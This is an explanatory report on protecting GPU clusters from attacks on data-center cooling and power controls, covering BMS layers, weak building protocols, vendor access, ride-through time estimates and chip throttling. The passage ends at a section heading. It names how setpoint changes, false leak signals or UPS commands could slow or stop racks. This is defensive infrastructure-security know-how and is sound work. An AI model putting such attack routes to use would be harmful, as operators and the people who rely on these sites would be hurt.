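# Protecting GPU clusters from attacks on data-center cooling and power controls

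## How cooling and power controls keep GPUs running

A GPU cluster is a large group of graphics processing units, the chips that train and run most AI models, linked to work as one computer. Nearly all the electricity a GPU draws turns into heat, so the building must supply power steadily and remove heat as fast as the GPUs produce it. It does this with pumps, valves, fans, chillers and switchgear, which are controlled by small networked computers. Engineers call these computers and their networks operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from the information technology (IT) that handles data. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), published by the US standards agency NIST, counts building automation as OT. In a data center, much of the OT belongs to the building management system (BMS), the software and controllers that run cooling, ventilation, power monitoring and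 alarms.

Large GPU clusters produce a lot of heat. NVIDIA's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview*, a template for very big sites, includes an example with 110,592 GPUs in 1,536 racks. A single rack in that family of designs draws 198 to 330 kilowatts (kW). A few years ago, builders planned data centers for 5 to 10 kW per rack, according to Lindsay Schulz and Sebastien Ye of the data-center landlord Equinix in *The Anatomy of a Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling System*. A rack of the new kind overheats within minutes of losing its cooling, so anyone who controls the cooling can stop the rack from computing.

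### From the chip to the outside air

Heat leaves the chip through a cold plate, a metal block with liquid running through it. In NVIDIA's Rubin servers, the liquid is three parts water to one part propylene glycol. It enters at up to 45 °C and leaves at about 55 °C, according to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*. The liquid circulates in the rack coolant loop, a closed circuit between the cold plates and a coolant distribution unit (CDU). The CDU contains pumps, filters, sensors and a plate heat exchanger, where the rack coolant passes its heat to water in the building's facility water loop without mixing with it. The facility water loop carries the heat outdoors.

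A little arithmetic shows why pump speed matters so much. NVIDIA's template asks for at least 1.5 liters of coolant a minute for each kilowatt, or about 0.025 kg a second. Warming a kilogram of water by one degree takes about 4.2 kilojoules, so the coolant's temperature rise is

1 kW ÷ (0.025 kg/s × 4.2 kJ/kg·°C) ≈ 9.5 °C,

which agrees with the ten degrees in NVIDIA's description. Halve the flow at the same load and the rise doubles. A controller can therefore heat the chips by slowing a pump while the temperature of the incoming coolant stays exactly where it should be.

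One coolant distribution unit (CDU) can serve many racks. In *Project Deschutes* (2026), Google engineer Hussam Kabbani describes a 2-megawatt (MW) design, which is enough for about six racks at 330 kW each or ten at 198 kW. Trane Technologies (2026) sells a unit with a capacity of up to 10 MW. *Otus Supercomputer* (2025) describes a cluster in which every rack depends on one central CDU, while its sister machine, Noctua 2, has a heat exchanger for each rack. Early observations suggest the centralized layout is more efficient, which gives operators an incentive to put more racks behind fewer controllers.

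Manufacturers include spare cooling equipment in case some of it fails. NVIDIA's template has one more coolant distribution unit (CDU) in each group than the load needs, and GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists CDUs with paired pumps. Spares work well when a pump wears out, but they protect much less against a bad command because the same software usually controls both the spare pump and the one it replaces.

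The facility water loop can release its heat outdoors through a chiller, a cooling tower or a dry cooler. A chiller refrigerates the water and can cool it below the temperature of the outside air. A cooling tower evaporates water, roughly 2.6 million gallons a year per megawatt according to NVIDIA. A dry cooler is a large radiator with fans, which evaporates no water but can't cool the loop below the temperature of the outside air. NVIDIA's 45 °C coolant lets dry coolers provide most of the cooling, with chillers needed for perhaps 1% of the year in some climates. The chillers would run on the hottest days, when the thermal margin (the temperature rise still available before equipment slows or shuts off) is smallest.

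In air-cooled halls, air handlers pass room air over pipes of cold water, and fans in each server blow that air across finned metal heat sinks. *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) cites a guideline from ASHRAE, the US society of heating and cooling engineers, that air entering the machines should stay below 27 °C. Because air spreads through the whole hall, neighboring air handlers can partly make up for one that fails. A liquid-cooled rack relies on only its own branch of pipe, and cold room air does little for a sealed server without fans. Many clusters need both systems. The NVIDIA GB200 racks described in *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* use both liquid and air, so a defender has two sets of cooling controls to protect.

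### From the grid to the rack

In the usual description, power flows from the grid through transformers and switchgear to an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a battery-backed unit that temporarily supplies power if the main supply fails, and then to the rack. A 2024 schematic from the equipment maker Vertiv follows this layout, with 1,700 kVA UPS units for the GPU racks and separate, smaller units for the facility's own equipment. Inside the rack, power shelves convert the supply to the direct current that the servers use.

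NVIDIA's 2026 template does this differently. Lines above 100 kilovolts feed a substation, which steps the voltage down to 34.5 kilovolts and splits the power between the network core and the GPU halls. UPS units back up the core network racks and the indoor mechanical equipment, but not the GPUs or the cooling plant on the GPU side. If power fails, that plant relies on water it has already chilled until generators start and it restarts automatically.

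What a hijacked UPS could do depends on where it sits. In Vertiv's layout, it sits directly between the grid and the GPUs, and a UPS can also send shutdown commands to connected machines. In NVIDIA's layout, an attack on the UPS would affect the network core, which may stop the GPUs from working together without cutting power to any of them.

The lack of a UPS for the cooling system is fairly defensible because, when the grid fails, GPUs without backup normally lose power too and stop producing heat. Large on-site batteries, which the template treats as optional, could change that. But if an attack hits only the cooling controls, the GPUs keep drawing full power while the coolant slows or warms.

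### The layers of control

Control engineers think of building automation in layers. *Leveraging Operational Technology and the Internet of Things to Attack Smart Buildings* (dos Santos, Dagrada and Costante, 2019) describes three: field devices, automation and management. Cisco (2026) uses a more detailed version for data centers. The table lists the parts of the BMS and the software that IT staff use.

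| Layer | What it can change | What happens when the layer above disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and actuators (thermometers, valves, pump drives) | Actuators move water, air or current directly; sensors change nothing, but everything above relies on their readings | An actuator holds its position or goes to a preset one, depending on the hardware the builder chose |
| Local controllers, each running one pump, valve, fan or chiller | The speed or position of that one machine | The controller keeps working toward its last setpoint (target value), if its design allows stand-alone running |
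| Supervisory control of a plant or loop | Setpoints for many local controllers, and which machines run | Programmed sequences carry on; site-wide coordination stops |
| BMS server and operator workstations | Settings, schedules and alarms across the site; power and coolant to whole racks | The BMS runs on its own defaults, provided someone configured them |
| Infrastructure-management and cluster software used by IT staff | Where jobs run, how much power racks may use, and requests to the BMS | Only people sit above this layer |

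The lower layers generally keep working without the upper ones. A CDU can hold a set pressure difference or flow by adjusting its own pump speed, which engineers tested in ASME's *Critical Cool Down*. A US Veterans Affairs specification, WBDG's *Direct-Digital Control System for HVAC* (2016), requires every mechanical system to work in stand-alone mode, and the San Diego Unified School District asks for much the same. These are purchasing requirements for hospitals and schools, so they are weak evidence about any particular GPU hall. A buyer would want to see the hall tested with its supervisory network disconnected.

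Wrong instructions from the building controller are harder to handle than a loss of contact with it. According to the controller maker Contemporary Controls, a controller supplied with a machine can run it alone but usually takes instructions from the building controller. If those instructions set the wrong temperature, the local controller will still hold it steadily.

NVIDIA's *BMS Integration Companion Guide* describes a shared message channel between the BMS and the cluster's software. An AI agent may calculate a better coolant temperature for a CDU and post it there, but only as a request, and the BMS decides whether to apply it. NVIDIA "highly" recommends that the BMS check each request against minimum and maximum values and a permitted rate of change, and return to a safe default if the agent stops communicating. These safeguards are sound, but they are only recommendations, and the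 contractor who sets up the BMS has to implement them.

Requests to cut off a rack matter more, because NVIDIA expects the BMS to act on them. Under NVIDIA's instructions for Mission Control, its cluster-management software, the BMS responds to a leak in a rack by opening every breaker that feeds the rack and closing its coolant valves. For a leak along a row, the BMS cuts power to all the racks in the row and stops the row's CDU. This is a sensible way to keep water off live electronics, but it also means that a leak signal can cause the BMS to turn off a row of healthy, cool machines.

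Cluster software also relies on data from the cooling and power systems. NVIDIA's *Architecture* lists power readings from the BMS, which help software divide electricity among racks, and leak reports, which prompt cluster software to move jobs elsewhere within seconds. A false reading or report could therefore disrupt computing without anyone changing the cooling or power supply.

### Why the equipment obeys strangers

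BACnet and Modbus are two common protocols this equipment uses to communicate. Modbus dates from 1979 and BACnet from 1995. Their designers wanted products from different makers to work together over slow, dedicated wiring inside a plant or building, where anyone able to send a message presumably belonged there. Many installations now send the same messages over ordinary computer networks but still rely on that assumption.

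BACnet by design lets clients issue commands and change values on other devices, which *Enhancing Attack Detection Capabilities in BACnet/IP Networks Using Machine-Learning Models* (2026) identifies as an inherent weakness. Modbus in its basic form has no security features. Newer versions of building protocols can verify the sender, but a 2019 survey by dos Santos and colleagues found that the security features were usually optional, that many buildings still ran older versions, and that devices commonly acted on every message they received. A secure form of BACnet exists, but its adoption has been limited so far. Pumps and chillers outlast several generations of servers, so old equipment will stay in use for a long time.

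This flaw alone does not let anyone in from the internet. The 2026 BACnet study assumes an attacker already on the building network, through a compromised office computer or physical access. Once there, the attacker can change a setpoint without a password or a software bug.

NVIDIA's newer message channel is more secure because it authenticates each program that connects and restricts which topics each may write to. But the BMS still has to communicate with the machines, and NVIDIA's own guide uses a BMS that polls its equipment over Modbus as an ordinary example. The channel's access controls do not protect a pump from someone on the pump's own network.

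### Why outsiders have a way in

Few operators can repair a chiller's control software themselves, so they rely on the manufacturer. Its technicians prefer to log in remotely, which saves a trip and restores cooling sooner. The contractor who programmed the building management system (BMS) often keeps remote access for the same reason. Cisco lists vendor access and fragmented ownership among the main difficulties in securing this equipment. Cisco sells products for this problem, but its description fits how data centers are built.

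A tenant that keeps its GPUs in a rented data center can depend on cooling and power controls that it has no right to inspect. Schulz and Ye suggest the quick-disconnect hose coupling at the rack as a logical boundary between the landlord's responsibility and the tenant's, but concede that the coolant flows across it and neither party fully owns it. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* makes the owner of the GPUs responsible for providing the BMS connection, even in a commercial data center where someone else may run the building.

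Optimization services are the newest addition. NVIDIA's template refers to Phaidra, a company whose AI agents coordinate cooling, power and workloads. Such a service needs live readings and, to save energy, some influence over setpoints. If it runs in an outside cloud, the connection that gives it this influence stays open across the site's boundary all day, whereas a repair technician's connection can stay closed between visits.

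Old accounts may be a bigger problem than any of this. Dos Santos and colleagues recount how a disgruntled former employee in Norway used old credentials that still worked to log into the building automation system of a supermarket in the Netherlands and shut down the cooling for its stored medicines. Store managers reacted in time to contain the damage. Canceling his account would have prevented the attack, whereas better protocols would not have.

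### Slower computing, shutdown and damage

An attacker who reaches these controls can produce three outcomes, and they differ most in what recovery takes.

**Slower computing** comes from throttling, in which a chip lowers its own speed and power to stay below a temperature limit. *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* reports that the V100, an older NVIDIA GPU, starts throttling at about 85 °C. False power readings could also slow computing if they led the site's software to lower the racks' power limits. Nothing breaks, and full speed returns once the settings or readings are corrected. Staff may take a while to notice the slowdown and even longer to suspect that cooling is the cause.

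**Shutdown** means the machines are off but intact. Heat can cause it, as two accidents in 2023 showed. On August 30, a lightning strike and voltage dip stopped chillers at Microsoft data centers in Australia, and some computing and storage equipment was shut down to prevent damage. According to *Data Centre Operations*, by the OT security company Dragos, the downtime lasted nearly 12 hours and some services had trouble for over four days. In October, a cooling fault at an Equinix site in Singapore disrupted two banks, and about 2.5 million payment and cash-machine transactions failed. An attacker might not need heat, since a false leak signal or a UPS command can turn off machines that aren't overheating.

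**Damage** leaves hardware that someone must repair or replace. To damage GPUs, heat has to get past the chips' own throttling and automatic power-off, so electrical faults may be the more direct route. The cooling equipment is also a target. Realcomm's *Control System Cybersecurity & What It Means to Buildings*, an opinion piece, describes a data center whose chiller motors were damaged when breakers at the electric utility reconnected out of step with the grid. One motor was out of service for weeks. The piece also says a UPS malfunction sent double voltage to British Airways servers in 2017. Both stories rest on the author's word, and neither establishes that an intruder was responsible. The chiller case still illustrates how a site can lose its cooling capacity for weeks while every GPU still works.

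## How long GPUs can run after cooling fails

Ride-through time is how long machines can keep running after they lose some or all of their cooling. For GPUs it ranges from a few seconds to several minutes, depending mainly on whether coolant still flows past the chips. If the chillers fail but the pumps keep running, the heat can spread through tonnes of liquid. If the pumps stop, only the cold plate and the little coolant trapped inside it can absorb each chip's heat.

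Operators cannot safely assume that dense liquid-cooled racks will tolerate a cooling failure for minutes. *COOLERCHIPS Kickoff meeting* (2023), a slide deck from the data-center reliability adviser Uptime Institute, describes cooling failures as tolerable "for minutes rather than seconds", which was reasonable for the air-cooled halls of the time.

### Estimating the time

Two formulas give a usable first estimate. The heat balance describes a loop that is working normally:

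Q = ṁ × c × ΔT

Q is the heat the coolant carries away, in kilowatts. The mass flow, ṁ, is how many kilograms of coolant pass each second. The specific heat, c, is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of coolant by 1°C, which is about 4.2 kJ for water and 3.9 kJ for the usual mixture of water and glycol. ΔT is how much the coolant warms as it passes through the rack.

Measurements on GPU-like hardware fit this well. In *Exploring the Impact of CRAH Unit Partial Failure in Hybrid-Cooled Data Centers* (2024), Heydari, Gharaibeh and colleagues ran three racks of electric heaters built to imitate GPU servers, with each rack drawing about 43 kW. They calculated from the coolant's flow and temperature rise that it was removing about 41 kW from one rack. The rest presumably escaped into the air.

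The storage formula applies once the loop can no longer get rid of its heat:

t = M × c × θ ÷ Q

Here t is the ride-through time in seconds, M is the mass in kilograms of the coolant that the heat can reach, θ is the thermal margin in degrees, and Q is now the heat going into the coolant.

Take eight racks of 130 kW each, about what a rack of NVIDIA's GB200 GPUs draws, for a total of 1,040 kW. Suppose the rack coolant loop holds 2,000 kg of coolant with a margin of 10 K. If the pumps keep running but heat rejection stops,

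t = 2,000 × 3.9 × 10 ÷ 1,040 = 75 seconds.

Ten tonnes of usable stored water with the same margin would add 10,000 × 4.2 × 10 ÷ 1,040, or about 400 seconds. NVIDIA's newer template allows for racks of 198 to 330 kW, which use up the same reserves much faster:

| Power per rack | Total for eight racks | Time with 2,000 kg of coolant | Time with ten tonnes of stored water as well |
|---|---|---|---|
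| 130 kW | 1,040 kW | 75 s | about 8 min |
| 198 kW | 1,584 kW | 49 s | about 5 min |
| 330 kW | 2,640 kW | 30 s | about 3 min |

Only the rack power in this table comes from published designs. The coolant mass depends on each site's pipes, and the best source is usually the contractor's record of how much coolant it took to fill the loop.

Some of a rack's heat goes into the air instead of the coolant. *Liquid Cooling in Data Centers*, an ASHRAE podcast with Seter, Demetriou and colleagues, gives a rule of thumb of 80% to liquid and 20% to air, which would stretch the 75 seconds to 94. But *Experimental evaluation of direct-to-chip cold plate liquid cooling* (Heydari, Gharaibeh and colleagues, 2023) found that liquid captured 94% of the heat from a 53 kW test rack, and servers without fans should come closer to 100%. It is therefore more cautious to use the full rack power, which assumes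 that all the heat goes into the coolant.

One way to find the margin is to subtract the site's coolant supply temperature from the highest the hardware accepts. *Liquid Cooling in Data Centers, Part 3* (Seter, Demetriou and Quirk, 2026) mentions an ASHRAE effort to settle on 30 °C as a common supply temperature. A site that supplies 30 °C coolant to hardware rated for 45 °C, such as NVIDIA's Rubin servers, has a margin of 15 K and can run 1.5 times as long as the table shows. A site that already supplies 45 °C coolant to the same hardware has no margin within the specification, though its chips may tolerate a few more degrees before throttling.

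The actual margin can also be larger than it appears from the contracts. Seter and colleagues describe how the server buyer asks for cooler liquid than the manufacturer requires, the landlord aims for a lower temperature than the buyer requested, and the design engineer aims lower still. This wastes energy, but it leaves more time before the GPUs overheat if cooling fails.

The storage formula assumes the coolant is evenly mixed, as in a stirred tank, but coolant flowing through pipes is not. At the minimum flow in NVIDIA's template, eight 130 kW racks need about 26 kg of coolant a second, so 2,000 kg takes about 77 seconds to go around the loop. If the heat exchanger suddenly stops removing heat, coolant that has just left the racks returns to them still about ten degrees too warm. If the supply pipes hold half the coolant, the warm coolant reaches the racks after about 38 seconds, roughly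 half the time the formula gives. The metal in the loop and any cold water left in the heat exchanger also absorb heat, which slows the warming. An estimate from this formula could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

For a better estimate, engineers simulate the cooling loop second by second. *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* (Wild, 2026) describes a simulation by Cundall, an engineering firm that sells this kind of analysis. It modeled a complete loss of grid power while batteries kept the servers running. In one scenario, with no backup for the cooling equipment and no stored cold water, temperatures passed ASHRAE's limits within seconds. Battery power for pumps and fans delayed the rise, but stored cold water helped most. In the liquid-cooled design with storage, the water entering every CDU stayed within limits throughout the outage. The chillers closest to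 the load received warm water and passed it on sooner than the others.

Cundall compared the model with a live test in October 2025 and found a difference of at most 0.2 °C. That comparison covered water entering and leaving the storage tanks, so it is weak evidence of how hot the chips would get. Wild also mentions a failure in Sydney where the returning water was so hot that chillers shut down again minutes after restarting. The reserve therefore has to last until the chillers are reliably removing heat, which can be well after they first switch on.

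Researchers who work on job scheduling have begun to apply the same reasoning to individual GPUs. *HeatCache* (2026) defines a "heat budget" as how much more heat a GPU's small liquid loop can store before the chip throttles. *ETCInfer* (2026) estimates the time to throttling in fan-cooled servers from a GPU's mass, specific heat and current temperature. Both are meant to help place work on cooler machines, but a live estimate would also show operators how much time they have in an emergency.

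### When the coolant stops moving

With the pumps off, the 2,000 kg of coolant in the worked example does almost nothing to delay overheating. Heat moves so slowly through a few meters of still liquid that the chips overheat while the coolant in the pipes stays cool. The liquid inside the cold plate also absorbs heat less effectively, because only the weak currents created by warming keep it moving.

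The best-known measurements come from Binghamton University in New York. In 2017, Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia, in *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers*, reported what happened when they switched off the pumps on a rack of 14 servers. These were ordinary servers with central processing units (CPUs), which the team had converted to liquid cooling. The most powerful were rated at 160 watts. The researchers varied the computing load, the coolant temperature and the type of server, and restarted the pumps before anything could suffer damage. They measured how long the 160 W processors took to start throttling, at about 87 °C:

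| Computing load | Coolant at 45 °C | Coolant at 20 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23 s | 34 s |
| 25% | 56 s | 82 s |
| Idle | 305 s | 353 s |

Load made much more difference than coolant temperature. Cooling the liquid by 25 degrees gave a fully loaded processor 11 more seconds, while cutting the load to a quarter gave it 33 more. The idle figures are less reliable, because the paper also reports that idle servers did not throttle at all. During a 60-second stoppage at full load, the 95 W processors throttled as well, but the 80 W ones did not. Hot chips also leak more current and so produce more heat. This leakage raised the power of the busy 160 W processors by 6% in the 45 °C test before throttling brought it down.

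In another run, the team moved the work off a server after its cooling failed, and the chip settled at a safe temperature. DCD's *ASHRAE publishes liquid cooling guidelines as chip power moves into uncharted territory* reports that ASHRAE now advises operators to plan such moves to finish before the first servers would throttle. That is feasible in 23 seconds with good automation, but a current GPU would probably throttle much sooner.

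These processors used far less power than a current GPU. *Generative Design for Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling for Data Centers* (2026) lists each GPU in NVIDIA's GB200 at 1,200 W, more than seven times the power of the hottest Binghamton chip. The converted servers also still had their fans, and about a quarter of each chip's heat left through the air even in normal operation. A sealed GPU server can't lose heat this way. However, a GPU's cold plate is larger and takes longer to warm.

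**Can a chip overheat in under a second?** Vertiv, which sells backup power for cooling pumps, claims that a high-power chip can reach its thermal limit "in under a second" after the coolant stops. In Vertiv's *DCD AI Week engineering thermal resilience for next gen workloads*, Steve Madara warns that the fluid cannot stop for more than a second. Neither claim comes with a measurement, but we can check both with simple arithmetic.

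Silicon alone would certainly heat that fast. A slab 1 mm thick and about 5 cm square weighs around 6 grams, and 1,200 W would warm it by nearly 300 degrees a second. But when a pump fails, the chip is still attached to its cold plate. The chip would warm by 25 K in one second only if it and everything its heat reaches could together store just 48 joules per degree, as much as 125 grams of copper or 12 grams of coolant. A GPU's cold plate, filled with coolant, probably stores several times as much.

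The Binghamton measurements allow another rough estimate. The processor produced about 140 W and took 23 seconds to rise from 61 °C to 87 °C, so the chip and its surroundings stored roughly 124 joules per degree, ignoring heat lost to the air. At 1,200 W, the same parts would warm by the same 26 °C in under three seconds. A GPU with four times the heat storage would take around ten seconds.

An estimate for a proposed data center in orbit is much longer. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) calculates that a 5 kW module weighing 25 kg would warm by about 0.4 K a second without cooling, using up a 25 K margin in about a minute. The calculation assumes the heat spreads through all 25 kg, but the metal nearest the chip would warm first. The design still calls for hardware to cut the power within a few seconds at most, on the grounds that moving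 the work elsewhere would take too long.

Vertiv's figure looks too short as a general rule, though it could be right for a chip already running close to its temperature limit. A 1,200 W GPU with the heat capacity of the Binghamton chip would take about half a second to reach its limit if it started 5 K below it. Vertiv also warns that thirty seconds is enough for permanent chip damage, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that the chip shuts down to protect itself. Its concern about the surrounding memory, power regulators and storage is more convincing, since those parts may not have the same protection.

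Whether the racks have one second or ten mostly affects the choice of backup. Both are too short for a person to respond, and a generator is probably too slow as well. A standby pump that starts within two or three seconds might save the racks if they have ten seconds, but not if they have one. Pumps also keep spinning briefly after they lose power, which adds a little time, but it isn't safe to count on it.

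### Slower pumps, warmer coolant and lost air

If coolant flow is only partly lost, the rack's temperature can level off. In the heat balance in *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026), coolant removes heat in proportion to its flow and to how much hotter the rack is than the incoming liquid. When the flow falls, the rack warms until the larger temperature difference makes up for the smaller flow, then stays at that temperature, which may or may not be below the throttling limit. With no flow at all, the rack loses only the small amount of heat that leaks into the room.

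When Alkharabsheh and colleagues switched off one of their two pumps, the flow fell by 32%, with little effect. In a separate test at full load, a similar cut raised the chip's temperature from 61.1 °C to 61.8 °C. These results can't be assumed to hold for a GPU cluster, because their server received much more coolant for its power. It got 1.1 liters a minute for a 140 W chip, or nearly 8 liters a minute per kilowatt, while NVIDIA's template requires 1.5 liters a minute per kilowatt. At NVIDIA's flow, a 32% cut increases the coolant's temperature rise across the rack from 10 °C to about 15 °C.

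A cooling failure would affect some chips more than others. In the cold-plate loops that Heydari and colleagues tested in 2023, coolant warmed up in one large cold plate before flowing through another. In a server with this arrangement, the second chip runs hotter and would normally throttle first. Because GPUs working on one job often have to wait for each other, a few throttled chips can slow down many more.

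Warmer supply coolant leaves the flow untouched. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) gives the relation in simplified form:

chip temperature = supply temperature + heat × thermal resistance

Thermal resistance is how many degrees hotter the chip is than the incoming coolant for each watt of heat. If the heat and the flow stay constant, the chip warms by one degree for each degree the coolant warms. Heydari and colleagues saw a nearly one-to-one rise in 2024, when a failure raised their coolant from 40 °C to 45.2 °C and their hottest simulated GPU from about 80 °C to 85 °C.

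Losing a chiller and raising a setpoint both send warmer coolant to the chips. After a chiller failure, the temperature keeps climbing, and the storage formula estimates how long the climb takes. A raised setpoint may warm the coolant by only a few degrees and then hold it there, with every GPU still running at full speed, but it leaves the site with less margin when something else fails. In the worked example, raising the supply temperature by five degrees would cut the 75 seconds to about 38.

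Loss of air cooling threatens the parts without cold plates, which in many designs include memory, power supplies and storage drives. By the 80/20 rule, a 130 kW rack puts 26 kW into the air, more than the 10 to 20 kW that Seter and colleagues give for an entire average cloud rack. The air-cooled parts warm more slowly than a chip without coolant. ASHRAE's *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a request for research proposals, cites time constants of 5 to 10 minutes for air-cooled servers, meaning roughly the time a server takes to complete two-thirds of a temperature change. An operator who watches only GPU temperatures could miss the problem, because the liquid would still be cooling the GPUs.

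In some halls, the liquid cooling depends on the room's air cooling because the CDUs blow their heat into the room instead of passing it to a facility water loop. Heydari and colleagues tested three racks with this kind of CDU in 2024, running them at 129 kW in total and then switching off one of the room's two air handlers. The cold air supplied to the CDUs warmed from about 21 °C to as much as 33 °C, and the CDUs lost about 8% of their cooling capacity. The hottest heaters took 15 minutes to climb from 80 °C to 85 °C, and the team then restarted the air handler.

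The fifteen-minute result is very weak evidence of how long racks can run after a complete loss of air cooling, because the coolant never stopped flowing and half the air handlers kept working. The racks also drew 43 kW each, a third of what a GB200 rack draws. The result may become less relevant too, since Seter and colleagues already consider CDUs of this kind inadequate for the densest new racks.

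### The measurements still missing

When ASHRAE invited proposals for its study in late 2025, it still took its figure of about 30 seconds at full load from the Binghamton experiments. It said nobody had published data on how fast coolant could safely warm during failures in systems with high-density processors. Engineers also did not know how the time to throttling would change with the supply temperature, the share of heat going to liquid or the size of a partial flow loss. ASHRAE warned that backup systems built for air-cooled halls, worth perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars across the United States, would probably fail to protect liquid-cooled machines. Those systems typically leave chillers and pumps without battery power.

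The request incorrectly states that the Binghamton team's earlier work compared a 50% loss of coolant flow with a total loss. The partial test cut the flow by only 32%, so it is not evidence that racks can safely run on half their coolant.

The planned tests would fill most of these gaps:

- **Flow:** the laboratory will cut the coolant flow by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.
- **Supply temperature:** it will repeat a total loss of flow with coolant at seven temperatures from 20 °C to 50 °C.
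- **Heat rejection:** it will stop the facility water pumps for 75, 150 and 225 seconds while the rack pumps keep running, with storage tanks meant to last one, two and three minutes. Each outage is a quarter longer than its tank should last, so the tests should show what happens when the reserve runs out.
- **Combinations:** it will then try at least 30 mixtures of these and other conditions.

Ride-through time depends on how failure is defined. In the request, 80 °C counts as throttling for electric heaters standing in for chips. The simulated GPUs in the 2024 air-handler test were already that hot in normal operation. In their February 2026 podcast, Seter and colleagues defined failure as 85 °C inside the chip or actual throttling. Anyone comparing ride-through times from different laboratories should check which limit each one used.

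ASHRAE (2026) awarded the project to the University of Pretoria for an estimated 36 months. In its request, ASHRAE set the start at April 2026 or later, so final results are unlikely before spring 2029. Hardware will have changed a good deal by then. In the same podcast, Dustin Demetriou, who chairs ASHRAE's subcommittee on IT equipment, said computing hardware is now on a one-year cycle. ASHRAE requested tests on the most powerful processors available, but the power it suggested for the computer models, up to 1,000 W per chip, is already below the GB200's 1,200 W.

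Reports from working sites don't provide this data either. In DCD's *How liquid cooling impacts uptime thinking*, Bruno Berti of the operator NTT says that its liquid-cooled sites, with more than 200 MW of capacity, have had no major failures, but that they have "a lot less time" to cope with any stoppage of flow. Because the pumps kept running, this record doesn't show how long the GPUs would have lasted without them. ASHRAE expects real failure data to be hard to get because companies are reluctant to admit to outages. It plans to collect the data through its own committee and publish it without manufacturers' names.

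Until the new results arrive, a site needs its own measurements. The safer first test is to stop heat rejection while the pumps keep running, with electric heaters in place of the GPUs. The rate at which the coolant warms gives the loop's real heat storage, which can replace the guessed mass in the formula. Testing how long a chip lasts without coolant flow is riskier, so it is better left to the server manufacturer, who can stop the coolant to one instrumented server and restart it before anything overheats. Before signing the contract, a buyer can ask how long the chip lasted and at what load and coolant temperature the manufacturer tested it.

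## What makes the machines slow down or shut off

Seven kinds of protection can slow or stop a GPU when its cooling or power goes wrong. The table lists them roughly from the chip outward. They may not trigger in that order, because a leak alarm or a message from a UPS can turn off a machine whose chips are still cool.

| Protection | What triggers it | Who can change the trigger | Does it work without the network? |
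|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Chip temperature, or a signal from the power supply | Firmware sets the hardware limits; administrators can choose a target temperature on some GPUs | Yes |
| Chip shutdown | A higher chip temperature | Presumably only someone able to alter the firmware | Yes |
| Power-off by the server's management controller | A temperature or leak reading inside the server | The controller's administrators and whoever supplies its firmware | Yes, unless the order comes from outside the server |
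| Leak response | Leak sensors in trays, racks and rows | Cluster administrators and the BMS contractor | Partly |
| CDU trip | Low coolant, a leak or a pump fault | The CDU's service technician and, on some units, the BMS | Usually |
| UPS-ordered shutdown | A low battery or a UPS fault | The UPS's administrators | Not in the usual arrangement |
| Operators cutting load | Alarms and human judgment | The operators | Rarely |

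### Limits inside the chip

NVIDIA's GPUs throttle in two stages. Software lowers the clock speed once the chip passes its maximum operating temperature. If the chip keeps warming, the hardware cuts the core clock to half or less. NVIDIA describes both stages in its documentation for nvidia-smi, the command-line tool that reports a GPU's condition. On newer models, the tool gives temperature as a margin that falls to zero at the maximum operating temperature and is negative above it.

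The steps are only a few degrees apart. On the H100, a widely used data-center GPU, the hardware stage begins 2 °C past the operating limit, according to NVIDIA's *Runbook* for its health-monitoring software. The RTX PRO 6000, a newer Blackwell workstation card, also begins that stage 2 °C past the limit and shuts down at 5 °C past it. Data-center versions may differ, so operators should read the figures from their own GPUs.

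Air-cooled machines can start throttling in a room that is only slightly too warm. Dell's *PowerEdge* support article covers a server with four A100s, an older GPU model. A fully loaded GPU in that server may reach 85 °C and throttle when the room air is above 28 °C, which is one degree above the 27 °C in ASHRAE's guideline.

An intruder in the BMS can't raise the temperatures at which a GPU slows down or shuts off. NVIDIA lets administrators choose a target temperature on some GPUs, but it describes no way to change the slowdown and shutdown temperatures. Even a cluster administrator would presumably need altered firmware to do that. The chip's own protection is therefore the most dependable of the seven and the least exposed to attacks on the building.

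How much throttling helps depends on what has failed. It works well when the coolant is too warm. In the 2024 tests by Heydari and colleagues, the hottest simulated GPU ran about 40 degrees above its coolant. If throttling halves the heat and the flow stays the same, that difference falls to about 20 degrees. The coolant can then warm by about 20 degrees before the chip is as hot as it was before throttling.

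Throttling does little to delay shutdown once the coolant has stopped. By the rough estimate used earlier, a large GPU and its cold plate absorb about 500 joules for each degree they warm. At half power, or 600 W, the chip would warm the three degrees from hardware slowdown to shutdown in about two and a half seconds.

QCT (2025), which builds GB200 servers, limits coolant to 45 °C entering a tray and 65 °C leaving it. At the flow in NVIDIA's template, coolant warms by about 10 °C, so a loop already supplying 45 °C liquid could lose half its flow before the liquid leaving the tray exceeded 65 °C. The operator is responsible for keeping the coolant within both limits, because the GPU reacts to its own temperature, not the coolant's.

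An external device such as the server's power supply can also slow a GPU by triggering what NVIDIA calls the power brake, which cuts the core clock by half or more. The nvidia-smi tool reports the power brake separately from thermal slowdown. If the power brake is active and the chips are cool, staff should look for an electrical fault or a false electrical signal.

Monitoring software can take a server out of use when a GPU runs slightly too hot. NVIDIA's NVSentinel has an optional check that treats a GPU past its hardware slowdown temperature as a fatal fault and stops new jobs from going to that server. Ordinary throttling does not trigger this check. NVIDIA warns that a badly wrong threshold in the server's stored data causes false positives, so a software error can take a cool server out of use.

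### The server's own controller

Each server also contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that keeps running when the main processors are off. It reads the server's sensors, controls any fans and can cut the power. It can do this without a network, but administrators normally connect it to one so that they can reach a crashed server. Anyone with administrator access to the BMC can then turn the server off, whatever its temperature.

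A BMC firmware update can cause overheating. The engineering blog vineethac (2026) describes GPUs that reached 87 °C and 88 °C after an update, when the alarm limit was 87 °C. The team and its hardware vendor traced the problem to a new fan-control method in the firmware. This is one engineer's account of one type of server, but operators whose fan-cooled GPUs run hot have reason to check recent BMC updates before suspecting the building's cooling.

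### Leak alarms and Mission Control

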